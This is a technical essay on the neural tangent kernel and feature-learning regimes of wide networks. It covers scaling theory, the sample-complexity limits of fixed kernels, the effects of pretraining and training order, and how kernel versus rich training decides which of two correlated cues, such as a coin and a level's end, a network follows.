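The factor in front of a wide network's sum of neurons also sets its output scale. With the factor n^(−1/2), the features stop moving as the width n grows. With the factor 1/n and a learning rate n times larger, they move by the same amount at every width, including in the infinite limit. The slope of the output with respect to each weight is then of order 1/n, so one step moves each weight, and each neuron's value, by order 1. Each neuron changes the output by order 1/n, and the n changes add up to order 1, as they do with the factor n^(−1/2). Before training, the neurons' random contributions mostly cancel, so the output of the network with factor 1/n is of order n^(−1/2) and vanishes at infinite width. Compared with 1/n, the factor n^(−1/2) amounts to an output scale of √n, which makes a network lazier as it widens even if nobody has chosen a large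 α.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that every stable, nontrivial scaling in a broad family gives either feature learning or a kernel limit, but never both. Each scaling sets the layer multipliers, the size of each layer's initial weights, and the learning rate as powers of the width. A scaling is stable if the hidden values and outputs do not blow up as the width grows, and trivial if training leaves the infinite-width output unchanged.

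The proof assigns each scaling an exponent r such that training changes the last hidden layer's values by order n^(−r). Stability requires r to be at least zero. In the infinite-width limit, the features change during training if r is zero. If r is positive, as in the NTK scaling, where it is 1/2, the features stay fixed and the output follows kernel gradient descent.

Yang and Hu define a kernel limit by how the output evolves and feature learning by how the hidden values evolve, so the theorem is not true merely by definition. It rules out, for example, an infinite-width limit in which the output responds to its errors through a more complicated fixed rule, such as one with higher-order terms.

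The theorem assumes fully connected networks, a tanh or smoothed-ReLU nonlinearity and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the dichotomy to adaptive optimizers, which rescale each parameter's update. In the lazy regime with these optimizers, a nonlinear counterpart replaces the kernel.

Yang and Hu also show that in any feature-learning limit of this kind, the initial output is zero and the trained function does not depend on the random initialization. In the limit, two feature-learning networks trained on the same sequence of examples therefore agree on every new input, unlike two lazy networks. If the data fitted two goals equally well, the random initialization would not affect which one an infinitely wide feature-learning network pursued.

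Among the feature-learning scalings, Yang and Hu recommend the maximal update parametrization, or µP. It lets every layer's weights change as much as possible without causing a blow-up, and for one hidden layer it is equivalent to the 1/n scaling. According to *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), µP is the only stable scaling in the family that satisfies the paper's feature-learning condition throughout training.

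### The first correction for finite width

A finite network with the NTK scaling is not completely lazy. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) calculate how it departs from the infinite-width limit by expanding the trained network in powers of 1/n, where n is the width. The leading term is the limit itself, in which only the initial output and its gradient matter. The 1/n term also involves the second and third derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters.

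The second derivative describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, so including it allows the kernel to change during training. The third derivative describes how the second derivative changes. With both terms included, the hidden representations adapt to the data, and the final function depends on the details of the training algorithm, which it does not in the strict limit. The remaining corrections are of order 1/n² or smaller.

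Depth matters too, because deviations accumulate from layer to layer. Roberts and Yaida find that the size of the corrections depends on L/n, the ratio of the number of layers to the width. A network with 20 layers of width 1,000 is therefore about as far from the limit as one with 10 layers of width 500. When the ratio is close to zero, the kernel limit describes the network fairly well. When it is small but not negligible, including the first correction gives an accurate description. When it is far above 1, the network behaves chaotically and varies so much between random initializations that the expansion fails.

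Roberts and Yaida argue that most practical networks have small ratios and that the first correction should describe them well. They checked their formulas numerically but chose not to include the comparisons. The expansion also starts from the kernel limit, so it treats feature learning as a small effect. In the student network with α = 0.1, the neurons turned towards the teacher's directions and grew considerably. These changes are hard to describe as a small correction to a network whose neurons do not move.

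### Long training and large steps

A network can also become less lazy as it trains. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a network and its linearization that grows as K²/α, where K is roughly the number of steps. Ten times as many steps require an α a hundred times larger for the same guarantee. If the loss is strongly convex (its upward curvature stays above some positive constant) and the linearized network can fit any set of labels, they prove that the gap stays of order 1/α however long training lasts.

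Squared loss is strongly convex in the outputs, but cross-entropy isn't, because it flattens as the network becomes more confident. The bound that holds for unlimited time therefore doesn't cover cross-entropy. This is consistent with the gaps Lee and colleagues found late in training.

Large steps can also take a finite network out of the lazy regime. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) describes an effect that Lewkowycz and colleagues discovered in networks with the NTK scaling and squared loss. If λ is the largest curvature of the loss at the start, training converges steadily for step sizes up to 2/λ and diverges above 4/λ. In between, the loss can rise at first while the network moves to a flatter region, and then fall. Yang and Hu note that leaving the lazy regime this way takes on the order of log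 n steps. Their theorem still holds because log n eventually exceeds any fixed number of steps. But the logarithm of a million is only about 14, so real training runs are long enough for the effect to matter.

### Whether larger networks are lazier

Most practical networks use the standard parametrization rather than the NTK scaling or µP. In this parametrization, the variance of each layer's initial weights is inversely proportional to its number of inputs, and all layers share one learning rate. Yang and Hu show that under plain gradient descent, this learning rate has to shrink as 1/n, where n is the network's width, to keep the outputs from diverging, and that the infinite-width limit is then a kernel limit. This would suggest that practical networks become lazier as they grow.

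But the best learning rates in practice shrink more slowly, often as about n^(−1/2). Haas and colleagues considered two explanations specific to finite networks, one of them the initial rise in the loss described above, and found that neither was enough. They attribute the difference to the loss function. Under squared loss, the training signal is the output minus the label, so an output that blows up produces an even larger update. Under cross-entropy, the signal is the predicted probability minus the label, and its size can never exceed 1. The outputs can therefore grow without limit while the hidden layers stay stable. For deep networks trained by plain gradient descent, they derive these regimes:

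| Learning rate | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as 1/n | Stable, features freeze | Stable, features freeze |
| Shrinks more slowly than 1/n but faster than n^(−1/2) | Training blows up | Outputs diverge, training is stable, features freeze slowly |
| Shrinks as n^(−1/2) | Training blows up | Outputs diverge, training is stable, hidden layers learn features at any width |
| Shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2) | Training blows up | Training blows up |

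The cases with diverging outputs are unstable by Yang and Hu's definition, so their theorem doesn't apply to them.

Haas and colleagues tested these predictions on fully connected networks up to 16,384 neurons wide and on GPT-style language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate shrank with width n as roughly n^(−1/2) in both types of network, and the best learning rate was usually close to it. In the fully connected networks trained with squared loss, the largest stable rate shrank as roughly 1/n.

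Language models usually train with Adam, an adaptive optimizer that normalizes the gradients. This changes the exponents, but the theory still predicts that the hidden layers keep learning features as the width grows. The exception is the first layer, whose features move less and less with width under the standard parametrization, with either optimizer.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) compared µP networks of different widths throughout training. Wide enough networks had nearly the same loss curves and outputs on individual test examples, and similar internal representations. The width needed depended on the task. About 128 channels were enough for one pass through five million small images, and about 512 for four passes through ImageNet, a larger and harder image dataset. Transformers trained on Wikipedia text needed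 a width of about 4,000, which is within the range of real language models.

The networks were not converging to a kernel limit. In the image classifiers, the inputs to the neurons followed a bell curve before training and a clearly different distribution afterwards. That new distribution was nearly the same at every large width, a consistency Vyas and colleagues did not find with the NTK scaling.

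Agreement across widths weakened with harder tasks and longer training, as narrower networks fell behind wider ones. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap, so random variation between initializations cannot fully explain it. When the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, the test losses converged, but the training losses did not, even at the largest widths they tried. On fresh data, wider networks stayed close to the feature-learning limit for more of their training. With this scaling, then, larger networks come closer to a limit in which features change during training.

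## What a fixed kernel cannot learn, or learns only with far more data

A network in the NTK limit can fit almost any function of its inputs. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel's eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs on a sphere, so training can reproduce any set of labels. For inputs of a fixed dimension, such a kernel can also approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, a property called universality. The limit's restrictions therefore concern what happens inside the network and how much data it needs.

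Universality depends on the architecture. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z for every neuron. Such a network therefore cannot fit the cube of an input, whatever its width or training method. Adding biases removes this restriction.

The 2021 forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, by the pseudonymous writer interstice, started a long discussion about the limits of universality, the ability to fit any function. In the comments, interstice distinguished universal methods from methods that need little more data than the best alternative. A universal kernel can still need so many examples to learn some simple functions that it is useless for them in practice.

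Another commenter asked whether a big enough random network might already contain a neuron that detects cars. Interstice agreed that it would, but expected such neurons to be extremely rare. In a trained network with 15,000 neurons and one car detector, one neuron in 15,000 detects cars. For a random network, interstice guessed one in 2⁵⁰, and said the number was made up. Since the kernel is an average over neurons, a feature that rare has almost no influence on it, so an infinitely wide random layer can contain every feature and still learn as if most of them were absent.

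### Outputs that train independently

Many networks have several outputs, such as one score for each possible action. In a network with one hidden layer, output k is

f_k(x) = n^(−1/2) · Σᵢ aₖᵢ s(wᵢx)

The outputs share the hidden weights wᵢ, but each has its own output weights aₖᵢ. An error on output l can affect output k only through the shared hidden weights, and the kernel that governs this effect is

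Θₖₗ(x, x′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ aₖᵢ aₗᵢ s′(wᵢx) s′(wᵢx′) x x′

When k and l are the same output, the factor aₖᵢ aₗᵢ is a square, so the terms add up. When they differ, the factor is a product of two independent random numbers with mean zero, so the terms mostly cancel and the average shrinks as n^(−1/2). For a ReLU network of width 10,000 and an input of length 1, the kernel of an output with itself is about 1, while the kernel between two different outputs is typically about 0.007. At infinite width, the kernel between different outputs is zero, so training one output leaves the others unchanged.

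With a fixed kernel, training one network on two tasks gives the same result as training a separate network on each. If one output learns to recognize eyes and another learns to recognize faces, labels for eyes don't help with faces, however many there are. In a feature-learning network they can help, because training on the eye labels changes hidden neurons that both outputs use.

The error for one output can still depend on the other outputs. Cross-entropy compares each output's score with the others', so raising one score changes the training signal for the rest. In the CoinRun agent, the critic also affects the training signal for the choice of actions. But in the limit, the changes that the critic's training makes to the hidden layers would not affect the actions.

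### What pretraining changes

Developers often train a network on one task with plenty of data and then continue on another with less. Suppose that training on an earlier dataset has produced the function f_A, and that the network then trains on new inputs X with labels Y, under squared loss, until it fits them. The kernel is the same in both stages, so the result is

f(x) = f_A(x) + Θ(x, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ · (Y − f_A(X))

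In this formula, pretraining changes only the starting function, so corrections from the new examples spread to other inputs just as they would without pretraining.

A good starting function can help, but only in a narrow way. If an input's kernel with every new example is zero, training on those examples doesn't change the network's output at that input. If f_A equals 1 there and the right answer for the new task is also 1, the pretrained network has no error, while a network that started at zero has a squared error of 1. If the new task reverses the sign, so that the right answer is −1, the network that started at zero still has a squared error of 1, but the pretrained network's is 4. Pretraining then makes the error larger, even though the two tasks depend on the same property of the input. A network that had learned a feature for that property could adapt to the reversed task by changing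 the sign of one output weight.

Developers commonly discard the pretrained output layer and train a new one, which removes even the starting function. Yang and Hu prove that in the NTK limit, pretraining then gives no advantage over random initialization, whether the second stage trains only the new output layer or the whole network.

### When the order of training doesn't matter

With a constant kernel, each step of gradient descent on an example xᵢ adds a multiple of Θ(x, xᵢ) to the output at x. After any number of steps on a dataset, in any order, the network's function is the initial function plus one such term for each training input:

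f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)

If the function fits every label, the coefficients satisfy Θ(X, X) · c = Y − f₀(X). This equation has exactly one solution when the eigenvalues of Θ(X, X) are all positive, so every training order that ends by fitting the whole dataset produces the same function.

The argument assumes that the kernel stays constant throughout training, that the runs start from the same function, and that the updates are plain gradient descent on inputs from this dataset. It also assumes that no input has two conflicting labels and that the loss has a finite target that training reaches, which is true of squared loss but not of cross-entropy.

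A small example uses the two-layer ReLU kernel from the earlier table and three inputs on a circle, at −60°, 0° and 60°. The initial output is zero. The dataset labels the input at 0° as 1 and the input at 60° as 0.

| Training | Output at −60° | Output at 0° | Output at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 0°, then fit 60° | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Fit 60°, then fit 0° | 0.47 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Any order, until both fit | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
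| First fit −60° to the label 1, then continue on the other two until both fit | 1.32 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows differ because training on one input partly undoes the fit on the other. Once the network fits both inputs, the order no longer matters. In the last row, the network fits the dataset exactly as before, but its output at −60° is more than twice as high. Later training on 0° and 60° only adds terms for those two inputs, so the term from −60° stays. If −60° belonged to the final dataset, with the same or a different label, earlier training on it would not affect the final outputs.

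When a network trains on a huge, varied dataset and then on a much smaller one, its behaviour on inputs unlike those in the second dataset depends mostly on the first dataset. Some arguments about deceptive AI systems use order-independence, which doesn't extend to this case.

Yang and Hu also point out that in a kernel limit, the current outputs, training data, loss and learning rate determine how the outputs change with further training. Two networks with the same outputs on every input therefore respond identically to the same further training. In a feature-learning limit, they can respond differently. Yang and Hu's example is a ReLU network whose output is zero everywhere. The next training step changes the output if the network is untrained, but has no effect if earlier training with a very large learning rate has left every neuron permanently inactive. The hidden layers of a network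 that learns features can thus retain effects of earlier training that no test of its current behaviour would reveal.

### Whether combinations of neurons still move

The original post claimed that kernel limits cannot do transfer learning at all. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed this at length in the comments, and both sides changed their positions.

Wentworth first doubted that individual hidden neurons stay fixed throughout training, but accepted this after interstice pointed to the proof by Jacot and colleagues.

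Wentworth's next objection was stronger. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look at weighted combinations of many neurons, and a sum of many tiny changes can be large. Interstice answered that a typical combination doesn't change noticeably, because the initial values in the sum are much larger than the changes. Wentworth replied that useful combinations are not typical. He expected principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the hidden values vary most across inputs, to pick out the combinations that had changed.

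Interstice then conceded that some combinations do move. The simplest example is the sum of the neurons' values weighted by aᵢ/√n, where the aᵢ are the initial output weights. This sum is the output that the changed hidden layer would produce with the old output layer, and training moves it by order 1. A researcher who knew which combination to check could therefore find a direction in the hidden layer that carries part of the learned function. But this direction contains only a copy of what the output already expresses, so it is not an intermediate concept that the network uses to work out its answer. Interstice suspected that all the moving combinations are of this kind but had no proof.

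Wentworth's expectation about PCA does not hold in the kernel limit. For a fixed set of inputs, the result of PCA depends only on the inner products between their hidden vectors. Yang and Hu show that these inner products, divided by the width, are the same before and after training. The directions in which the hidden vectors move during training account for too small a share of the total variation to affect the result.

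On transfer, Wentworth argued that the starting function can speed up training and affect which of many possible solutions the network reaches. Both points follow from the formula for pretraining. Interstice withdrew the claim that transfer is impossible and said instead that the amount of transfer is the minimum possible. For example, two tasks that both involve eyes are similar enough only if the eyes relate to the output in the same way in both.

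Wentworth had also found an experiment on transfer with tangent kernels that seemed to work. Interstice read the study and reported that it used the kernel of a network that had first been trained in the ordinary way. The result is evidence that a learned kernel can transfer, which is compatible with both views, but it does not show how well the kernel of an untrained network would do.

### Word embeddings and few-shot learning

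Yang and Hu tested the difference on two tasks that depend on learned representations. One was Word2Vec, an early method for learning from text, in which a linear network with one hidden layer learns to predict a word from the words around it. The hidden vector for each word then serves as its embedding. In a good embedding, the positions of words reflect how their meanings are related, so subtracting "woman" from "queen" and adding "man" leads to "king".

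The networks trained on two extracts from Wikipedia, the smaller of which had 100 million characters and 71,291 different words. The test was the share of such word analogies that the embeddings answered correctly:

| Network | Smaller extract | Larger extract |
|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| Width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| Infinite width, feature learning | 43.31% | 56.45% |
| Infinite width, NTK | 0.0% | 0.0% |

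The finite networks used µP, the scaling that keeps features changing during training at every width, and they approached the feature-learning limit as they widened. The zeros follow from the theory, because the embeddings stay random in the NTK limit and each answer is therefore a random choice among more than 71,000 words. The test uses only hidden vectors, where the NTK limit is weakest by construction, and doesn't measure how well the same network would predict missing words.

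The few-shot experiment compared the networks' answers instead. It used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In each task, a network received one example of each of five characters and had to classify new drawings of them, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Before the test, the networks were trained with MAML, a method that repeatedly draws a small task, adapts the network to a few examples, measures the adapted network's error on other examples from that task, and changes the starting parameters to reduce that error.

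The network kept its output layer between the two stages, so the NTK limit could benefit from a better starting function. Without a nonlinearity, the NTK limit reached 41.68%, while a feature-learning network with no nonlinearity and only eight hidden neurons reached 64.54%. Both can compute only linear functions of the image, so the gap comes from how quickly each can adapt to five examples, not from what they can express. Yang and Hu also found that linear networks with feature learning did better than ReLU networks in the kernel limit, so on this task learning features helped more than having a nonlinearity.

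### Why some simple functions need so much data

The amount of data a fixed kernel needs is easiest to calculate for functions that depend on only a few of the input's properties. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) analyses kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, as the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth does. If the inputs vary about equally in all d directions, such a kernel needs roughly d^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, it learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ and almost nothing of the rest.

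This is because the kernel has no preferred direction, so it gives the same eigenvalue to every pattern of a given degree, and the number of such patterns grows quickly with the degree. In 100 dimensions there are 100 independent linear patterns, 5,049 purely quadratic ones and 171,600 purely cubic ones. A target that contains only one cubic pattern is as hard for the kernel to learn as one that contains all of them.

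Take inputs with 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates and the target y = z³, where z is the input's coordinate along one unknown direction u. This target is the sum of a linear part, 3z, and a purely cubic part, z³ − 3z. The linear part accounts for 9/15 of the variance and the cubic part for 6/15. The theorem gives the following approximate picture for the kernel, in which the boundaries are orders of magnitude:

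| Number of examples | What the kernel learns | Share of variance left as error |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 100 | Almost nothing | 100% |
| 100 to 10,000 | The linear part | 40% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Still only the linear part | 40% |
| Well above 1,000,000 | The cubic part too | Near 0% |

The third row shows no improvement because the target has no quadratic part. The kernel's capacity to learn quadratic patterns goes unused.

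Unlike the kernel, a two-layer ReLU network with biases can change its features. If its output and biases start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves each neuron's weights in proportion to the average of y · x over the examples on which that neuron is active. The expected movement is a multiple of u for every neuron, because z³ is larger when the input lies further along u. With 5,000 examples, the average of y · x over the whole dataset already has a cosine of about 0.98 with u. The best cubic function of the input's component along that estimated direction explains about 94% of the variance in the target, while the kernel would still explain 60%.

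This calculation separates finding the direction from fitting a curve along it, whereas real training mixes the two stages, but it shows where the advantage comes from. In the NTK limit, the hidden weights also move towards u, but only by order n^(−1/2), which is too little to make the neurons respond more strongly to that direction than to any other. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) summarizes theoretical results showing that, on inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the NTK has no advantage over a kernel built from polynomials and cannot exploit a target's dependence on only a few directions.

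The gap is larger still for some targets, such as a single neuron. Ghorbani and colleagues cite results showing that a trained network with one hidden neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, or roughly 460 when d is 100. The kernel's error stays above some fixed level if the number of examples grows only as a power of d, whatever the power, because a single neuron's response generally contains polynomials of every degree.

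### Parities and staircases

A similar limit applies to every fixed kernel, including ones without rotational symmetry. Suppose each input is a list of 100 values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them, a function called a parity. There are 161,700 ways to choose the three positions, and the resulting parities are uncorrelated with one another.

A kernel predictor that starts at zero is a weighted sum of functions Θ(x, xᵢ), one per training example, and the labels affect only the weights. With m examples, the possible predictors therefore span at most m dimensions. Averaged over the 161,700 parities of three positions out of 100, they can capture at most a fraction m/161,700 of the variance, which is 6.2% for 10,000 examples. This limit holds for any kernel. A designer who knew the right three positions could build a kernel that worked for that parity, but it would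 have to do worse on others. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all positions alike, so on random inputs it does equally badly on all the parities.

The examples contain more than enough information, since picking out one of 161,700 possibilities takes about 17 bits and each noise-free label supplies up to one bit. But pure parities are also hard to learn by gradient descent on a network. The label has no correlation with any single position or pair of positions, so the gradients early in training carry almost no information about which positions matter.

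Staircase functions remove this obstacle. An example is

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where each term adds one new position to the product before it. The label is correlated with x₁, so a network can begin by learning a feature for x₁. When x₁ is +1, a higher x₂ raises the label on average, and when x₁ is −1, it lowers it. A network that already represents x₁ can pick up this pattern, and can then find x₃ in the same way.

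Learning the lower steps doesn't help a fixed kernel learn the higher ones. Each of its predictions is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels, so fitting y gives the same result as fitting the three terms separately and adding up the predictions. The term x₁x₂x₃ therefore takes as many examples to learn as it would alone. In the cubic example, too, learning 3z didn't help the kernel learn the rest.

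In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared networks with their NTKs on a family of staircase functions and on functions that depend on only a few directions in the input. The two had similar errors on small datasets, but beyond about 1,000 examples the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower.

These results matter for goals because an outcome such as "the agent has reached the coin" is a simple function of a few properties of a situation, but a complicated function of the pixels on a screen. By universality, a fixed kernel could express a preference for that outcome, but whether it would learn one from a realistic amount of training depends on how well the relevant properties match patterns that the kernel learns easily.

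### When kernels keep up

The bound for polynomials assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions, and real data rarely do. Ghorbani and colleagues also studied inputs that vary more in the directions that matter for the label. Let d₀ be the number of those directions and r² the ratio of the variance along them to the variance along the others. The dimension d in the bound is then replaced by an effective dimension:

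d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

Suppose that in the cubic example, u lies among ten directions in which the inputs have ten times the variance they have in the other ninety. The effective dimension is then 10, and the kernel needs on the order of 10³ = 1,000 examples instead of a million, because the inputs vary most in the directions that matter for the target.

Images have this structure to some degree, because the variation between them and the information about what they show lie mainly in broad, gradual patterns of light and dark. Ghorbani and colleagues found that two-layer networks and their kernels were about equally accurate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They then added noise to the fine detail of the images in both the training and test sets, which made the inputs vary more equally in all directions. The kernels' accuracy fell quickly, and by much more than the networks'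 did.

They also tried the reverse, replacing the broad patterns with noise so that only the fine detail carried information about the label. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and its NTK performed comparably on the original images, but the kernel's performance fell much faster as the noise increased. Since the architecture and labels stayed the same, these experiments support the explanation that kernels do well when the directions that carry information about the label are also the ones in which the data varies most.

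A close match on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a kernel will match a network elsewhere. The amount of data also matters. In Göring and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the NTK of a convolutional network kept up with the network until about 10,000 of the 50,000 available training examples were used.

Interstice described another study, which compared ordinary training with the solution given by the same network's initial empirical NTK. The kernel's accuracy was lower by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet, and widening the networks narrowed the gap without closing it. Wentworth had argued that kernels seemed to capture everything important about networks' performance, but said this result moved him moderately towards interstice's view. Interstice also noted that researchers have put less effort into kernels for hard tasks, because the computing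 resources a kernel needs grow with the square of the number of examples.

### A kernel that has learned

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, looked for the point in training at which the gap between network and kernel disappears. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 normally up to some moment, then replaced each network with its linearization at that moment and continued training. Linearization fixed the kernel, so the runs differed only in how long the kernel had been able to change before then.

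After fewer than three or four passes through the training data, the learned kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of 3. It performed as well as the fully trained network between 15% and 45% of the way through training. Fort and colleagues report similar results for several architectures.

The problem with the NTK limit is more that its kernel is fixed before the network is trained on any data than that it uses a kernel at all. Late in training, a constant kernel can describe well what remains to be learned, but by then the kernel contains features that the network learned from the data. The NTK limit does not explain how those features arose.

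### How far features move and how useful they are

Göring and colleagues found that networks whose features change more do not generalize better, at least by the usual measures of change. One might expect them to if learning features is what lets networks beat kernels. The study compared how much a network's internals changed during training with the benefit of feature learning, defined as the NTK's test error minus the network's.

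The main test used shuffled labels. Randomly reassigning labels among the training examples leaves nothing to learn that would apply to new inputs, so a measure of useful feature learning should give very different results for true and shuffled labels. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the empirical NTK changed about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. The number of features in the last hidden layer that account for 95% of the output also did not distinguish the two cases.

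On staircase functions, with more than about 3,000 examples, the NTK changed more for true labels than for shuffled ones. This difference vanished when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, but the test error stayed about the same. A perfectly lazy network would have had the kernel's much higher error, so the network must still have learned useful features at this output scale. The overall change in the NTK therefore doesn't reliably show whether a network has learned useful features, because a small change in the right direction can matter more than a large one in other directions.

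Conversely, Göring and colleagues note that a network can generalize well with hardly any change in its representations if its initial kernel already suits the task, as the kernels in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments suited unaltered images. The initial kernel does not suit staircase functions, and there the networks could beat it only by changing their features. Still, a network that has memorized random labels may have reorganized its hidden layers as thoroughly as one that has learned a concept, so evidence that representations changed does not show what, if anything, they came to represent.

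## Which goal a fixed kernel follows when the training data fit two

The NTK limit predicts which of two goals a network will pursue when the training data fit both, and its prediction can differ from what a feature-learning network does.

### The kernel as a prior over goals

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* opens with CoinRun and argues that the network's prior, its preference among functions before seeing any data, determines whether it learns to pursue the coin or the end of the level. The post proposes the NTK as this prior. It rejects a preference for functions that short programs can compute, because parity is hard for a network to learn even though a very short program can compute it.

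A kernel defines a Gaussian distribution over all the ways of labelling a set of inputs. For inputs X with labels Y, the logarithm of the probability density is, up to a constant,

−½ Y · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y = −½ Σᵢ (vᵢ · Y)² / λᵢ

where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors of the kernel table, each of length 1, and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues. A labelling is improbable if it contains much of a pattern with a small eigenvalue. To predict behaviour in a new situation, one adds the new input to the training set, tries several labels for it and compares the densities. The most probable label is always the kernel regression prediction.

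According to the post, this precise notion of simplicity tells us "not too much" about alignment, because abstract questions, such as whether a network is deceptive, are hard to express in terms of sine-wave eigenfunctions. The post expresses hope for two kinds of later results: a proof that some network is very unlikely to learn a tree search, and a test of whether a network treats a lion in the snow as more similar to a husky in the snow or to a lion in grass.

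The objection is stronger for deception than for CoinRun. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end" each imply a list of outputs on the test screens, and a researcher can use the formula to score both lists without interpreting an eigenfunction. Deception has no such list, because a deceptive network and an honest one can give the same outputs on every input a researcher thinks to include.

The post's own attempt at prediction went badly. In the comments, one of its writers describes a three-layer ReLU network, trained on five points, whose curve had two odd bumps near zero. To test whether the prior predicted the bumps, the writer calculated its density for test points at different heights. At one bump, the density increased with height, as hoped, but it kept increasing until the label was about 3, and the network's curve had no such spike. At the other, the density was higher for a point on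 the opposite side from the bump. The writer concluded that there was a misunderstanding in the theory or the code.

The second explanation is at least as likely as a failure of the theory, since Jacot and colleagues' predictions for networks trained on four points of a circle were close. The kernel is one possible cause. The formula printed in the post has no biases, so for single-number inputs it can only produce functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero. Such functions cannot fit five arbitrary points, and the inverse in the density formula then does not exist. If the test used that formula, its results are not evidence about the network.

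### Two cues that always agree

A simple calculation shows which goal a kernel follows. Let c be +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and define p the same way for the end of the level. The input is the pair (c, s·p), where s is the strength of the second cue relative to the first. For example, s could be greater than 1 if the end wall fills more of the screen than the coin. The label is c, the correct direction. Throughout training c = p, so the only examples are (1, s) with label 1 and (−1, −s) with label −1.

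For an infinitely wide linear network, the NTK is proportional to the inner product of the inputs. The kernel prediction is therefore the linear function w₁c + w₂sp that fits the labels with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Fitting them requires w₁ + s·w₂ = 1, and the smallest solution is w₁ = 1/(1 + s²), w₂ = s/(1 + s²). When the cues separate, with the coin to the right and the end to the left, the output is

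(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

which is −0.6 for s = 2 and about −0.10 for s = 1.1. The network moves towards the end of the level in both cases, but at s = 1.1 only by a narrow margin. The two-layer ReLU kernel without biases gives exactly the same outputs. The labels here reverse sign when the input does, and for such labels that kernel acts as a linear one.

Under the prior, "follow the end" is 1.45 times as probable as "follow the coin" when s = 2 and 1.09 times as probable when s = 1.1. These ratios depend on the overall scale of the kernel. They are not the proportions of trained networks that would follow each goal, because the spread of trained networks does not follow the Bayesian formula.

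Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a simple network that can leave the lazy regime. It computes

f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ

so each input has its own pair of weights and no connection to the others, which is why the network is called diagonal. It can express the same functions as ordinary linear regression. All the weights start at the same size, so the output starts at zero. If that size is large, training is lazy and finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, known as the minimum-L2 solution. As the size approaches zero, training instead finds the minimum-L1 solution, which has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. No kernel has this preference.

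In the two-cue problem, the minimum-L1 solution puts all its weight on the stronger cue. Fitting the training data takes a coefficient of 1/s with the end alone and 1 with the coin alone. If s is above 1, any mixture has an L1 norm greater than 1/s, so the solution uses only the end, and its output on the test input is −1 whether s is 1.1 or 2.

This happens because each uᵢ changes at a rate proportional to the error, the strength of its input and uᵢ itself, so small weights grow exponentially. When u² for the coin has grown 1,000-fold, u² for an end cue of strength 1.1 has grown by a factor of 1,000^1.1, or about 2,000. When the coin's u² has grown a millionfold, the end cue's has grown about four-millionfold. Smaller initial weights must grow for longer before the network fits the labels, so the ratio shifts further toward the stronger cue. In lazy training the weights change by only a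 small fraction of their initial size, so the two coefficients keep the ratio s to 1 throughout.

The transition can be calculated exactly from the formula that Woodworth and colleagues derive for this network:

| Initial size of each weight | Output when s = 2 | Output when s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (lazy limit) | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.87 | −0.23 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.42 |
| 0.0001 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
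| 0.00000001 | −1.00 | −0.94 |
| Approaching zero | −1 | −1 |

When the cues are nearly equal, the model commits fully to one of them only if its initial weights are extremely small. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that the initial weights need to be only moderately large to approximate the L2 solution but may have to be exponentially small to approximate the L1 solution. They suspect that experiments in the true limit may be computationally infeasible. Deeper versions of the model move towards the L1 solution sooner as the initial weights shrink. A real feature-learning network is therefore more likely to rely heavily on one cue than to ignore the other completely.

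The diagonal network receives the coin and the end as ready-made inputs and learns only how much weight to give each. Its kernel changes during training, but it never has to learn to detect a coin from pixels, so it illustrates how training selects among features but not how they form.

### When the two regimes pursue different goals

Both kinds of training follow the stronger of two cues and differ only in how decisively, but with more cues they can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the coin has strength 1.5 and three other cues, such as the wall, the background and the slope of the ground, each have strength 1. All four agree in training, but in a test level the coin points right and the others point left. The lazy solution weighs each cue by the square of its strength and outputs (2.25 − 3)/(2.25 + 3), or about −0.14, so it goes left. The minimum-L1 solution uses only the coin, so it outputs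 +1 and goes right.

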